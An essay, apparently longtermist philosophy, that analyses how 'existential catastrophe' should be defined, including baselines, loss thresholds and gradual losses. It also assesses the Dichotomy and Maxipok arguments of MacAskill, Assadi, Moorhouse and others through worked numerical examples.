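A different event, perhaps a political compromise so unlikely beforehand that it didn't affect the expected value, might lock in a future worth 25. That is a loss of 29% of expected value, or 75% of the best attainable value. The table shows which of these losses count as existential catastrophes at thresholds of 50% and 80%.

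| Future locked in | Baseline | Loss | Catastrophe at 50%? | Catastrophe at 80%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth 10 | Expected value (35) | 71% | Yes | No |
| Worth 10 | Best attainable (100) | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Worth 25 | Expected value (35) | 29% | No | No |
| Worth 25 | Best attainable (100) | 75% | Yes | No |

More generally, locking in a future counts as a catastrophe if that future is worth less than (1 − α) times the baseline. If the baseline is expected value, the cut-off is 17.5 at a threshold (α) of 50% and 7 at a threshold of 80%. If the baseline is the best attainable future, the cut-offs are 50 and 20. Switching baselines moves the cut-off further than switching thresholds does.

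The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who defended the broad view used a different baseline, comparing each lock-in with "the worlds without any such lock-in". If poor survival in the example is itself a lock-in, the remaining futures have an average value of 60 (30 ÷ 0.5), so a future worth 10 is a loss of 83%.

Now keep the same three futures but make the forecast more pessimistic. Extinction still has a probability of 20%, but poor survival has 77% and the best future only 3%:

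0.20 × 0 + 0.77 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 = 10.7

Locking in a future worth 10 now loses only about 7% of expected value, so it isn't close to a catastrophe at either threshold. Locking in a future worth 25 raises expected value by about 134%, enough to count as an existential eucatastrophe, even though locking in the same future was a moderate loss under the first forecast. Measured against the best attainable future, it is still a 75% loss, and so still a catastrophe at the 50% threshold.

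An outcome can change category even though life in it stays the same. This is easier to accept if the category describes what an event does to humanity's prospects, just as the same job may be a setback for one person and a lucky break for another. Using expected value as the baseline also leads to more sensible choices in the pessimistic forecast. Someone who instead used the best attainable future as the baseline, with a 50% threshold, would reject a guaranteed future worth 25 to preserve a 3% chance of avoiding "catastrophe", although the alternative is worth only 10.7 on average.

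The disadvantage is that people can't classify an outcome without forecasting everything else that might have happened. An optimist and a pessimist may agree about every detail of a proposed world government and about how good each kind of future would be. The optimist could still call the government a near-catastrophe and the pessimist could call it a eucatastrophe, because they disagree about what would happen without it.

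### When nearly every future is a catastrophe

If the baseline is the best attainable future, the category can include almost everything. In the pessimistic forecast, poor survival is a 90% loss compared with that future, so at a threshold of 80% it counts as a catastrophe along with extinction, and existential risk is 97%. If the baseline is expected value, only extinction counts, and existential risk is 20%. Both figures come from the same forecast, but without an explanation they would look like a disagreement about the future.

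Real forecasts might look like the pessimistic one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value of a "best feasible" future, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time. Everyone is very happy and free to live almost as they wish, war has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. The paper argues that even this world could fall far short. For example, if people never left the solar system, they might achieve less than a billionth of the value of a galaxy full of flourishing life.

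If that is right and the galaxy is the baseline, locking in the common-sense utopia would be an existential catastrophe even at a threshold of 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "existential catastrophe" for a future of near-zero value, and MacAskill thinks people often use the term this way in practice. Under their scheme, the common-sense utopia would presumably count as surviving without much flourishing. But a billionth of the best feasible value is also very close to zero, so it is hard to see why this utopia would not count as a catastrophe too.

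Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between the best outcome and near-term extinction. The best outcome is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble is better than having that future for certain. On this measure, a future loses more than 80% of the best attainable value only if it is worse than a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to gamble a common-sense utopia on those terms, and they can consistently deny that it would be a catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious, because it would mean hoping for a 60–40 gamble between the best outcome and extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful.

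Ord accepts a version of this consequence. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, something that "simply locks in the current state" would count as an existential catastrophe. His example is permanently giving up further technological progress.

In the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) treats such consequences as a reason to narrow the concept. A civilisation might live happily on Earth until the sun dies and never spread across the universe. If that is an existential catastrophe, Arepo argues, then so is persuading everyone to accept a theory of population ethics on which there is no need for ever more happy people. Arepo favours theories that add up everyone's wellbeing, but doesn't want them built into the terminology. Arepo also complains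 that nobody has said how much wellbeing must be missing before a long-lived civilisation counts as a catastrophe.

Arepo raises another problem with treating "unrecoverable" as a matter of probability. On some assumptions, the risk of early extinction is already high enough to keep the expected value of the future low compared with the astronomical value it might have had. In that case, humanity may already be in an unrecoverable state. The pessimistic forecast is an example, if a 3% chance of the best future is too remote to count as a real prospect. The expected-value definition handles this better because it requires an event that reduced expected value, so if humanity's prospects were always this poor, no catastrophe has happened yet.

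But using expected value as the baseline doesn't fully prevent the category from expanding. Suppose a galaxy-wide civilisation has a one in a million chance of arising and would be worth a billion common-sense utopias. That chance alone is worth 1,000 common-sense utopias (10⁹ × 10⁻⁶), so locking in a single common-sense utopia would destroy 99.9% of expected value. A one in a million outcome lies beyond the 99.99th percentile, so Moorhouse and MacAskill's "best feasible" future would be more modest. The expected-value baseline could then be much more demanding than theirs.

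Even if good futures are a narrow target, they may not be unlikely. A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), compares them with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it. If future people aim for the best outcome and often reach it, most of the probability could fall on the non-catastrophic side of the line, even with the best future as the baseline.

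### Losses that arrive gradually

The examples so far involve a single event, but humanity could also lose most of its future slowly. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. Convergence Analysis goes further and says that an existential catastrophe need not look like a catastrophe. It cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a world that goes badly wrong without people ever agreeing that it has.

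Ord's method works if there is a point of no return. Suppose instead that expected value falls in four steps, each removing 30% of what was left, perhaps as one large country after another permanently abandons elections. Starting from 35, expected value falls to 24.5, then 17.2, then 12.0, and finally 8.4, which is 24% of the original (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). No single step comes near a 50% threshold, so someone who checked each event separately would conclude that no existential catastrophe had occurred.

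Each step still matters a great deal, because preventing any one of the four would have raised the final expected value from 8.4 to about 12, an increase of 43%.

The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances can handle this case, because it compares any two times. Humanity lost 76% of expected value between the beginning and the end, so an existential catastrophe occurred over that period. At a 50% threshold, two steps are enough, because they remove 51%. An 80% threshold would require a fifth step, which would bring the loss to 83%.

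Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on which period people choose. People can also miss a catastrophe if they choose a long period. If a dictatorship takes over in one century and people overthrow it in the next, expected value may be the same at the end of the second century as at the start of the first. Comparing only those two dates would reveal neither the catastrophe nor the eucatastrophe.

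A much lower threshold would include more gradual losses. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi propose a category of "grand challenges", which includes any event where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. All four steps would easily qualify. But this threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale. A thousand successive losses of 0.09% would remove 59% of expected value, though none of them would qualify.

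### Whether the exact threshold matters

Michael Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis article, doesn't think vagueness about the fraction of potential that must be lost is a serious problem. He would amend Ord's definition to say that an existential catastrophe destroys "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential, since "destruction" alone might suggest that nothing is left. He accepts that "the vast majority" is imprecise, but doubts that estimates of existential risk would change much if the threshold were 75% or 99%. He thinks the more important questions are what "potential" is and what it means to lose it.

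The three-future example supports him when expected value is the baseline. The original forecast has an expected value of 35, so a 75% threshold covers futures worth less than 8.75, and a 99% threshold covers those worth less than 0.35. None of the three futures lies between those figures. Extinction is the only catastrophe under either threshold, and existential risk is 20%.

With the best attainable future as the baseline, the 75% threshold puts the cut-off at 25 and the 99% threshold puts it at 1. Poor survival lies between them, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only under the 75% threshold. Raising the threshold from 75% to 99% lowers the estimate of existential risk from 70% to 20%, or from 97% to 20% in the pessimistic forecast. Aird is therefore right that the meaning of "potential" matters more than the threshold, but under some meanings the threshold matters too.

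His range also leaves out the 50% threshold that Greaves considers reasonable. Even with expected value as the baseline, poor survival in the original forecast is a loss of 71%. That counts as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%, so existential risk is 70% at the lower threshold and 20% at the higher one.

The difference between two estimates is the probability of the futures between their cut-offs. Aird's reply therefore holds when that probability is small, as it would be if nearly all possible futures were either very good or close to worthless. In a remark quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom similarly says the whole concept is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply" into very good and very bad ones.

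Aird's point is about the total risk, but the threshold can still matter for a particular project. Suppose negotiators are trying to prevent a treaty that would lock in a future worth 15% of the best attainable, and that this future has a probability of 1%. Raising the threshold from a 75% loss of value to a 99% loss would lower the estimate of existential risk by only one percentage point, but the negotiators' work would no longer count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

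## Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Thresholds and baselines matter only if some likely futures fall between the possible cut-offs. Suppose every likely future is worth either 0 to 2 or 95 to 100, where 100 is the best attainable. Defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of at least 10% would then classify every future the same way as defining it as a loss of at least 95%. Improvements other than avoiding catastrophe would also matter comparatively little, because making a good future as good as possible gains at most 5, while turning a bad future into a good one gains at least 93. If futures instead ranged evenly from 0 to 100, the choice of cut-off would change how most of them are classified, and a great deal of value would depend on improvements that nobody could describe as avoiding catastrophe.

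Much of the argument about terminology therefore depends on where likely futures lie on this scale. That is partly a factual question about what people will do and partly a moral question about what is worth having.

In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply. He warned that a principle can be made safer by weakening it until it only says "do what is best", which is no use to anybody. But he accepted that people would need a more complicated calculation if many equally plausible scenarios varied continuously. He saw some reason to expect a sharp division, since extinction is close to all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. He also allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, and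 that the long-term outcome would vary with them.

Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. One commenter on his post saw the future as a pass-fail test: humanity either builds a self-improving AI with stable, good goals or loses the chance for ever. Beckstead accepted that such thresholds might exist, but he also took seriously a future of decentralised markets and democracies. People there might divide resources according to wealth, leaving less for those who would use them well. Or a constitution might favour some groups and need such a large majority to amend that nobody ever fixed it. Either flaw could permanently reduce the future's value by a moderate fraction.

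### From two clusters to Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's remark into a precise claim called Dichotomy, which concerns the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of that difference over possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". There is a substantial probability of low or near-zero value, a substantial probability of high value, and very little probability of anything in between. The words "no matter what actions we take" make the claim much more demanding. Even if the forecast has two clusters, Dichotomy is false if somebody could move good futures into the range between them.

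MacAskill and Assadi need two more assumptions to get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, and they consider both fairly innocuous. One is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the bad cluster. The other is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. If Dichotomy and both assumptions hold, nearly all of the benefit of any near-best action comes from making catastrophe less likely rather than from making surviving futures better.

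The assumption about differences within a cluster has to be stronger than it looks. Suppose the bad cluster is worth 1, the good cluster is worth 97, and the good cluster has a probability of 80%. Moving one percentage point of probability from bad to good gains 0.96. Raising the value of every good future from 97 to 98 gains 0.8, which is almost as much, even though an increase of 1 is tiny compared with the gap of 96 between the clusters. Differences within the good cluster are negligible only if they are small compared with the gap multiplied by the change in probability that people can achieve. If someone expects to reduce existential risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the good futures must be very close in value for the differences between them to be negligible.

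### Whether good societies become the best ones

Bostrom suggests that good civilisations approach the best course. If so, futures would fall into two clusters, very good and nearly worthless, even if civilisations start out very different. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough while the rest escape. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value will eventually achieve something like 90%.

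Dichotomy could also hold if civilisations converged on something well short of ideal. If cultural competition pushed every surviving civilisation towards the same mediocre arrangement, their futures would be worth roughly the same, and trying to improve them would achieve little.

MacAskill and Assadi's main counterexample is an immortal dictator with all the power in the world. Nobody competes with the dictator, so cultural evolution doesn't constrain the regime, and society could take any form from the best possible to the worst. For every such regime to end up near the best, every possible dictator would have to discover what is valuable and then promote it. But a dictator could learn what is valuable and not care. One who expected to be persuaded by moral arguments could avoid hearing them to keep the same goals.

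This is a good argument against the claim that convergence is inevitable, but a weaker one against the claim that it is likely. Immortal dictators may be rare, and many of their regimes would be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes anyway. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a free society could fail in similar ways. People might never work out what is valuable, might put their own interests first, or might be unable to undo earlier decisions.

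A more careful argument for convergence begins with how people spend money. Economists call a person's preferences quasilinear if the benefit of spending on one thing tails off while the benefit of spending on another doesn't. Let x be what a person spends on themselves and y what they spend on moral causes, and suppose that their satisfaction is:

U = 1,000 × ln(x) + y

This person cares only weakly about morality and spends the first 1,000 units on themselves. After that, spending another unit on themselves would satisfy them less than giving it to moral causes, so they give away the rest. They keep half their resources if they have 2,000 units, but only a millionth if they have a billion. If the future is rich enough, nearly all its resources might therefore go to moral causes, even if people are mostly selfish today.

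The calculation shows that preferences that don't tail off will win, but these may not be preferences for what is actually good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that somebody might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Rivalry can also create preferences that don't tail off. Someone who wants to be the richest person is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend everything on morality may also be mistaken about what is good. They might, for example, fill space with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

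A commenter on the EA Forum gave a partial answer, arguing that if future people want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, they can pool their evidence and should come to similar views about what is right. They would then make similar choices, so surviving futures would look alike even if everyone were wrong. The commenter accepted that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't give them the same goal.

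### Whether value has a ceiling that is easy to reach

Futures could also cluster near the top because there is a limit to how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi's example is a bounded form of total utilitarianism:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one person's wellbeing, with zero for anyone who never exists, and f always increases but never passes some limit. One example is tanh, which levels off at 1. A total wellbeing of 2 gives a value of 0.96, and ten times as much wellbeing gives a value of almost exactly 1. Almost any large, happy civilisation would then be nearly as good as possible, and the only serious way to fail would be to die out early.

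Many people's intuitions fit the view that value has an upper limit. Hardly anyone would give up a common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. An upper limit also prevents a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome from outweighing everything else.

But the limit must fall within a fairly narrow range. If today's world already had a total wellbeing of 2 on the tanh scale, humanity could gain less than 4% more, so the future would not hold enormous value to protect. If even the common-sense utopia had a total wellbeing of only 0.002, its value would also be about 0.002, and most surviving futures would be far below the limit.

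A limit on the value of the whole universe causes a different problem. If there are vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range any smooth value curve is almost a straight line. Someone who accepts the limit should therefore act much as if value had no limit, while worrying more about losses than gains. The limit would also make the best choice today depend on how happy ancient societies and distant aliens were, which seems absurd to MacAskill and Assadi.

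Moorhouse and MacAskill consider applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. This avoids the problem with aliens, but such a theory can prefer one option to a second even when the second has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some.

Bad futures add to the problem, because badness doesn't seem to have a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system that will be full of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. The only way to prevent this is to use a technology that might end civilisation painlessly beforehand but might instead make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is justified only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (MacAskill and Assadi give the condition as a probability below 0.1, which is right for the chance of the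 larger hell.) Many people would find that threshold about right, whereas making a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better.

If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the worst futures can vary enormously in how bad they are. Making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could then be the most valuable thing anyone does, even if it didn't move that future into the good cluster. The same commenter on the EA Forum doubted that such futures are likely, because beings whose lives were worse than death could choose to end them, unless somebody was deliberately making them suffer as a threat. This assumes that they would have that choice, which farmed animals today do not have.

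How a theory combines goods and bads also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two methods. One applies the limit to goods and bads separately, and the other subtracts the bads first and applies the limit to what remains. Suppose that f(x) = 1 − 2⁻ˣ, and that humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad. The first method values these options at about 0.50 and 0.97, so it favors the second option. The other method values them at about 0.998 and 0.97, so it favors the first.

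| | 10 good and 1 bad | 5 good and no bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods and bads separately | f(10) − f(1) ≈ 0.50 | f(5) ≈ 0.97 |
| Goods minus bads | f(9) ≈ 0.998 | f(5) ≈ 0.97 |

If a theory treats goods and bads separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can ruin an otherwise very good future. In a civilisation that spans the accessible universe, one star system's worth of bads could be enough to lose half the possible value. If the theory instead subtracts bads from goods first, a little suffering does less damage, but the theory has a strange implication. A million galaxies of misery would cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, leaving a future no better than extinction, and adding one utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great.

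Dichotomy would be plausible if the forgiving version were right, because most survivors would end up near the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of theories have this feature and that those theories have serious problems, though they do not claim to have refuted them.

### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

The last of MacAskill and Assadi's three arguments is that some way of using matter and energy may produce far more value than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. They call the hypothetical best product "valorium". For someone who cares only about pleasure, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that devoted itself to valorium would be enormously valuable, and any other would be close to worthless by comparison. This argument doesn't need convergence or an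 upper limit.

To test this, MacAskill and Assadi consider the likely uses of resources in futures without near-term extinction. They exclude uses that are harmful or worthless, and uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average value of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses close to the very best.

How good the future is likely to be depends on what people are likely to do, and some of them will be trying to do good. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that alone doesn't make a worthless future likely. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet General Motors makes cars reliably.

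The evidence about human experience is mostly self-reported. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss he felt with epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating. In a preliminary survey that both papers cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their next most intense. That suggests experiences vary a lot, but reaching a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings. It is also hard to know what people mean when they call one remembered experience "twice as intense" as another.

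Research on perception suggests the opposite. The sensation of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so doubling the stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. There could still be very large differences between kinds of experience. As MacAskill and Assadi say, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

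They also ask readers to imagine being offered ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of their lives. The alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years no better than being unconscious. Most people would probably choose the guarantee, or at least hesitate, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they know. But nobody can imagine an experience that no human has ever had. Evolution may also have made human pain stronger than human joy, because an animal can die in minutes but can't gain anything comparable that quickly. A being with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

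Other theories of wellbeing make the comparison even harder. If wellbeing means getting what you want, we have to decide whether a being gains more from satisfying stronger desires. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying an ordinary sunset.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism. *No Easy Eutopia* leans more towards large differences, and argues that even uncertainty about them makes the expected distribution very uneven. The two positions are compatible because *No Easy Eutopia* relies on a smaller difference in value. Its argument that most surviving futures fall short of half the best attainable value only requires the best uses of resources to be more than twice as good as most others, whereas the argument for Dichotomy requires them to be about a thousand times as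 good.

### Dividing resources among groups

Even if valorium exists, people might use it for only part of the future. Suppose that the best use of a galaxy is worth 1,000 and every other likely use is worth 1. If one group controls everything, the average galaxy is worth either 1,000 or 1, exactly as Dichotomy requires. But if people who want the best use control 30% of the galaxies, the average is:

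0.30 × 1,000 + 0.70 × 1 = 300.7

That is about 30% of the best possible future. Other shares give other intermediate values, and raising the share to 31% adds about 10 per galaxy. Individuals can also split their own resources between valorium and private projects. MacAskill and Assadi count division among their two general objections to Dichotomy because it applies even if one of the arguments for Dichotomy is right.

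The commenter who made the argument about pooling evidence thought that division could have the opposite effect. If enough groups share the universe, their differences average out, and surviving futures are all worth about the same. Suppose that all groups have equal resources, each independently has a 20% chance of choosing the best use, and other uses are worth nothing. With one group, the future is worth either 0 or 100. With ten groups, it is usually worth between 0 and 40. With a million groups, it is worth almost exactly 20. Futures then fall into two clusters again, at 0 for extinction and 20 for survival, which suggests concentrating on survival until the division has taken place.

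The objection shows that division alone doesn't rule out two clusters. But the upper cluster is now at only a fifth of the best attainable value, and that level could change. If the best attainable value is 100 and the chance of survival is 80%, increasing each group's chance of choosing well from 20% to 21% adds 0.8 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds only 0.2. Dichotomy therefore requires the average to be hard to influence, and the commenter thinks it would be.

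The averaging also depends on the groups choosing independently. If a million settlements inherited their values from the same few founders, they might make the same mistakes, and the future would depend heavily on who the founders were. MacAskill and Assadi are thinking of a fairly small number of blocs with different values, and the original objection holds in that case.

### Averaging over theories

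MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is based on uncertainty. Suppose that one theory puts half of all futures at 0 and half at 100, while another spreads them evenly from 0 to 100. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible should put 40% of the probability between 10 and 90, which is half of the 80% that the second theory puts there. Their combined forecast therefore includes middling values, even though they may well accept Dichotomy.

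They recognise that this does not necessarily follow, because the theories may disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose that the good futures in the theory with two clusters are worth 10,000 rather than 100. On a common scale, the combined forecast then has a 25% chance of 10,000 and a 75% chance of at most 100. Everything outside the high-value cluster is worth at most 1% as much as the futures in it, so the combined forecast is dichotomous again.

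The difference in stakes also affects choices. If the spread-out theory is right, making every future 10% better gains 5 on average, or 2.5 after multiplying by the 50% chance that the theory is right. If the two-cluster theory is right, moving one percentage point of probability to the good cluster gains 100, or 50 after multiplying by that theory's 50% chance. Someone can therefore be quite doubtful about Dichotomy and still base most of their decisions on it.

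One might argue that the best futures are better if Dichotomy is true, because societies will converge only if there are objective moral truths, and without such truths nothing matters very much. MacAskill and Assadi reply that objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, since people could still ignore them or bind themselves to other goals in advance. The commenter on the EA Forum also disputed that little matters without objective moral truths, because someone who rejects them can still think that helping the poor matters just as much.

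To compare the other theories, people need an exchange rate between them. They might assume that all theories agree on the difference in value between the best outcome and one of zero value. In that case no theory has higher stakes than another. Or they might assume that the theories agree about something ordinary, such as how bad it is to stub a toe. The best futures are then far more valuable if valorium exists than if it doesn't. MacAskill and Assadi consider five such methods, and none of them makes the best futures more valuable if value has a low upper limit than if it doesn't.

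The stubbed-toe method would support Dichotomy if it were reliable, but it can let very unlikely theories dominate. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the theory that the best uses are 1,000 times as good as most others, a 1% chance to 100,000 times, and a 0.1% chance to ten billion times. Multiplying each chance by its ratio gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million. The least likely theory contributes the most, and an even more extreme one would dominate that. Unless confidence falls as fast as the ratios grow, the expected value has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the method gives too much weight to theories on which the gains are enormous. This counts against one defence of Dichotomy, but it doesn't show how much weight such theories should have.

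*No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice in which the exchange rate determines the answer. "Eutopia" here means a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Riskier option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three equally plausible utilitarian theories. On the first, which sets no limits on value, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two, which set an upper limit, it is worth 0.8. One of those two has no meaningful lower limit. If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three theories, the safer option is much better than the riskier one, which is far worse than extinction. If the theories are instead adjusted to vary by the same amount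 overall, the two options are close, with the safer one slightly ahead. If the theories are compared in pairs, based on where they seem to agree, the riskier option is much better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first of these exchange rates. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that exchange rate, the discovery would have reduced the weight someone gave the unlimited theory to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

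Applying Maxipok to this choice raises the same difficulty. On a theory with an upper limit, the safer option has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 70% for the riskier one. On the unlimited theory, a common-sense utopia worth 0.0001 is nearly worthless, so the safer option has only a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Someone can believe that futures fall into two clusters on both theories and still not know which option to choose under Maxipok.

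### How a single flaw can spoil a future

Survivors could also miss out on the best futures by getting one important thing wrong, a possibility that averages across theories leave out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even today's world is deeply flawed according to most moral views, though the flaw differs between views. For some it is factory farming, for others extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. Future people could make less obvious mistakes. They might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that humans lose all influence. They might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no friendships or understanding, which would be ideal if only pleasure matters but nearly worthless if other things matter too.

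Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value near 0 for any one factor makes the whole product small. Their figures fit a model with five factors. The mean value is about 0.03 (½⁵), while a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48.

The model supports the claim that great futures are a narrow target, but it doesn't support Dichotomy. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, about 81% of futures fall below a tenth of it, about 17% fall between a tenth and a half, and under 2% exceed half. Values are concentrated near zero and become gradually less common as they rise, without a second cluster. The middle group also accounts for more than half of all expected value, so treating those futures as either nearly worthless or very good would misjudge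 most of the expected value.

The factors, however, describe what happens if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. People may make that effort, as engineers did to achieve flight in Forethought's comparison with aircraft. If people reach the best outcome when they aim for it well and miss it when they don't aim for it, futures could form two clusters after all, and many of the futures in which humanity survives would be in the bad one. That would fit the broad view, because helping people to aim well would reduce existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

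In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader agreed that the target is narrow but disliked Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of a near-best future to an island that a ship must find. The reader preferred to think of society as the ship, already moving through better and worse waters. On this view, humanity will probably miss the island whatever it does, so it makes more sense to improve the ship and head for a very good region that is easier to reach. This advice assumes that there are worthwhile futures between the near-best and the nearly worthless, which Dichotomy rules out.

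Moorhouse also argued in the thread that even a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could contain more joy and freedom than all of history so far. He said the series left out futures worse than extinction to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. Including them would add a negative tail to the five-factor model.

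### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt gives the moderate reply to *Against Maxipok* in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. On this view, most harmful lock-ins leave less than 10% of the available value. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi's strong version of Maxipok led them to an equally strong version of Dichotomy, which he finds fairly implausible.

His alternative covers only lock-ins with predictable long-term effects. On this view, even if futures vary widely in value for reasons nobody can predict, that variation is no reason to abandon Maxipok as a rule of thumb.

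Suppose there are ten possible lock-ins, equally likely and equally easy to prevent. Nine are catastrophes that would leave 5% of the available value, and one would leave 60%. If the available value is one unit, preventing all ten saves 8.95 units (9 × 0.95 + 0.40), of which 8.55 come from the catastrophes. Somebody who ignored the tenth lock-in would miss about 4% of the benefit. If five of the ten would leave 60%, somebody who ignored those five would miss about 30%. Even a single 60% lock-in could account for much of the benefit if it were much easier to prevent than the others.

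Cotton-Barratt offers the 10% figure as an intuition, and the five-factor model doesn't support it. If a lock-in fixes one factor at random and leaves the other four open, expected value falls by more than 90% only when that factor ends up below 0.05, which happens in one in ten of the cases where the lock-in makes things worse. Lock-ins that fix several factors at once would do more damage. A totalitarian government might do this by controlling people's freedom, culture and treatment of other beings. So his claim is more plausible for whole systems of government than for single laws or treaties.

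### What evidence would change people's minds

Someone who accepts Dichotomy should become less confident in it if several powers with different values seem likely to share advanced technology or space, with none able to overrule the others. Evidence that thoughtful people keep different values after long reflection would also count against Dichotomy. We can begin to test the argument about wealth by checking whether people devote a growing share of their money to causes they think are good as they become richer. For the argument to support Dichotomy, those causes should also become more alike. Billionaires who kept accumulating wealth, or who funded opposing causes, would be evidence against Dichotomy, though even the largest fortune today is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy.

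Someone who rejects Dichotomy should reconsider if a single group seems likely to take control of everything, since its choices could then succeed or fail as a whole. Dichotomy would also be more plausible if people from very different traditions reached the same moral conclusions and acted on them even when this required some personal sacrifice, or if there were better evidence that the best experiences are hundreds or thousands of times better than good ones. That evidence would need a more reliable method than asking people to compare memories, and even then it might not apply to minds very different from ours.

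No experiment can show whether a galaxy of happy people is billions of times better than one happy planet. Two people could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether futures form two clusters, because one thinks value keeps growing with size and the other doesn't.

Cotton-Barratt's version is easier to examine because it concerns lock-ins that people can foresee. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists candidates, including the first global government, the legal status of digital beings and the rules for dividing space, but it doesn't estimate how much value each would leave. If careful estimates put most of them below 10%, someone working on trajectory changes would have good reason to treat existential risk as a guide to nearly everything that matters. If many were between 20% and 80%, and people could influence them with reasonable effort, Cotton-Barratt would have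 good reason to give up the weaker version too.

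## Whether the classification helps people decide

An estimate of how much value would remain after a lock-in is useful no matter how the lock-in is classified. If people could estimate the value and probability of every future, they could compare projects without deciding which futures count as existential catastrophes.

### Why moving the line leaves the total unchanged

The expected value of the future depends on how good each possible future is and how likely it is. Neither depends on whether anyone calls that future a catastrophe. A new definition can therefore move part of a project's benefit from one category to another without changing the total.

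In the earlier example with three futures, extinction is worth 0, poor survival 10 and the best future 100, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. A project that moves one percentage point of probability from poor survival to the best future would raise expected value from 35 to 35.9.

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one stays at 80%, so under MacAskill and Assadi's formula the whole gain of 0.9 is trajectory impact, the benefit of making non-catastrophic futures better. If poor survival also counts, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 30% to 31%, and the formula gives an existential impact of 1.0 (0.01 × 100) and no trajectory impact.

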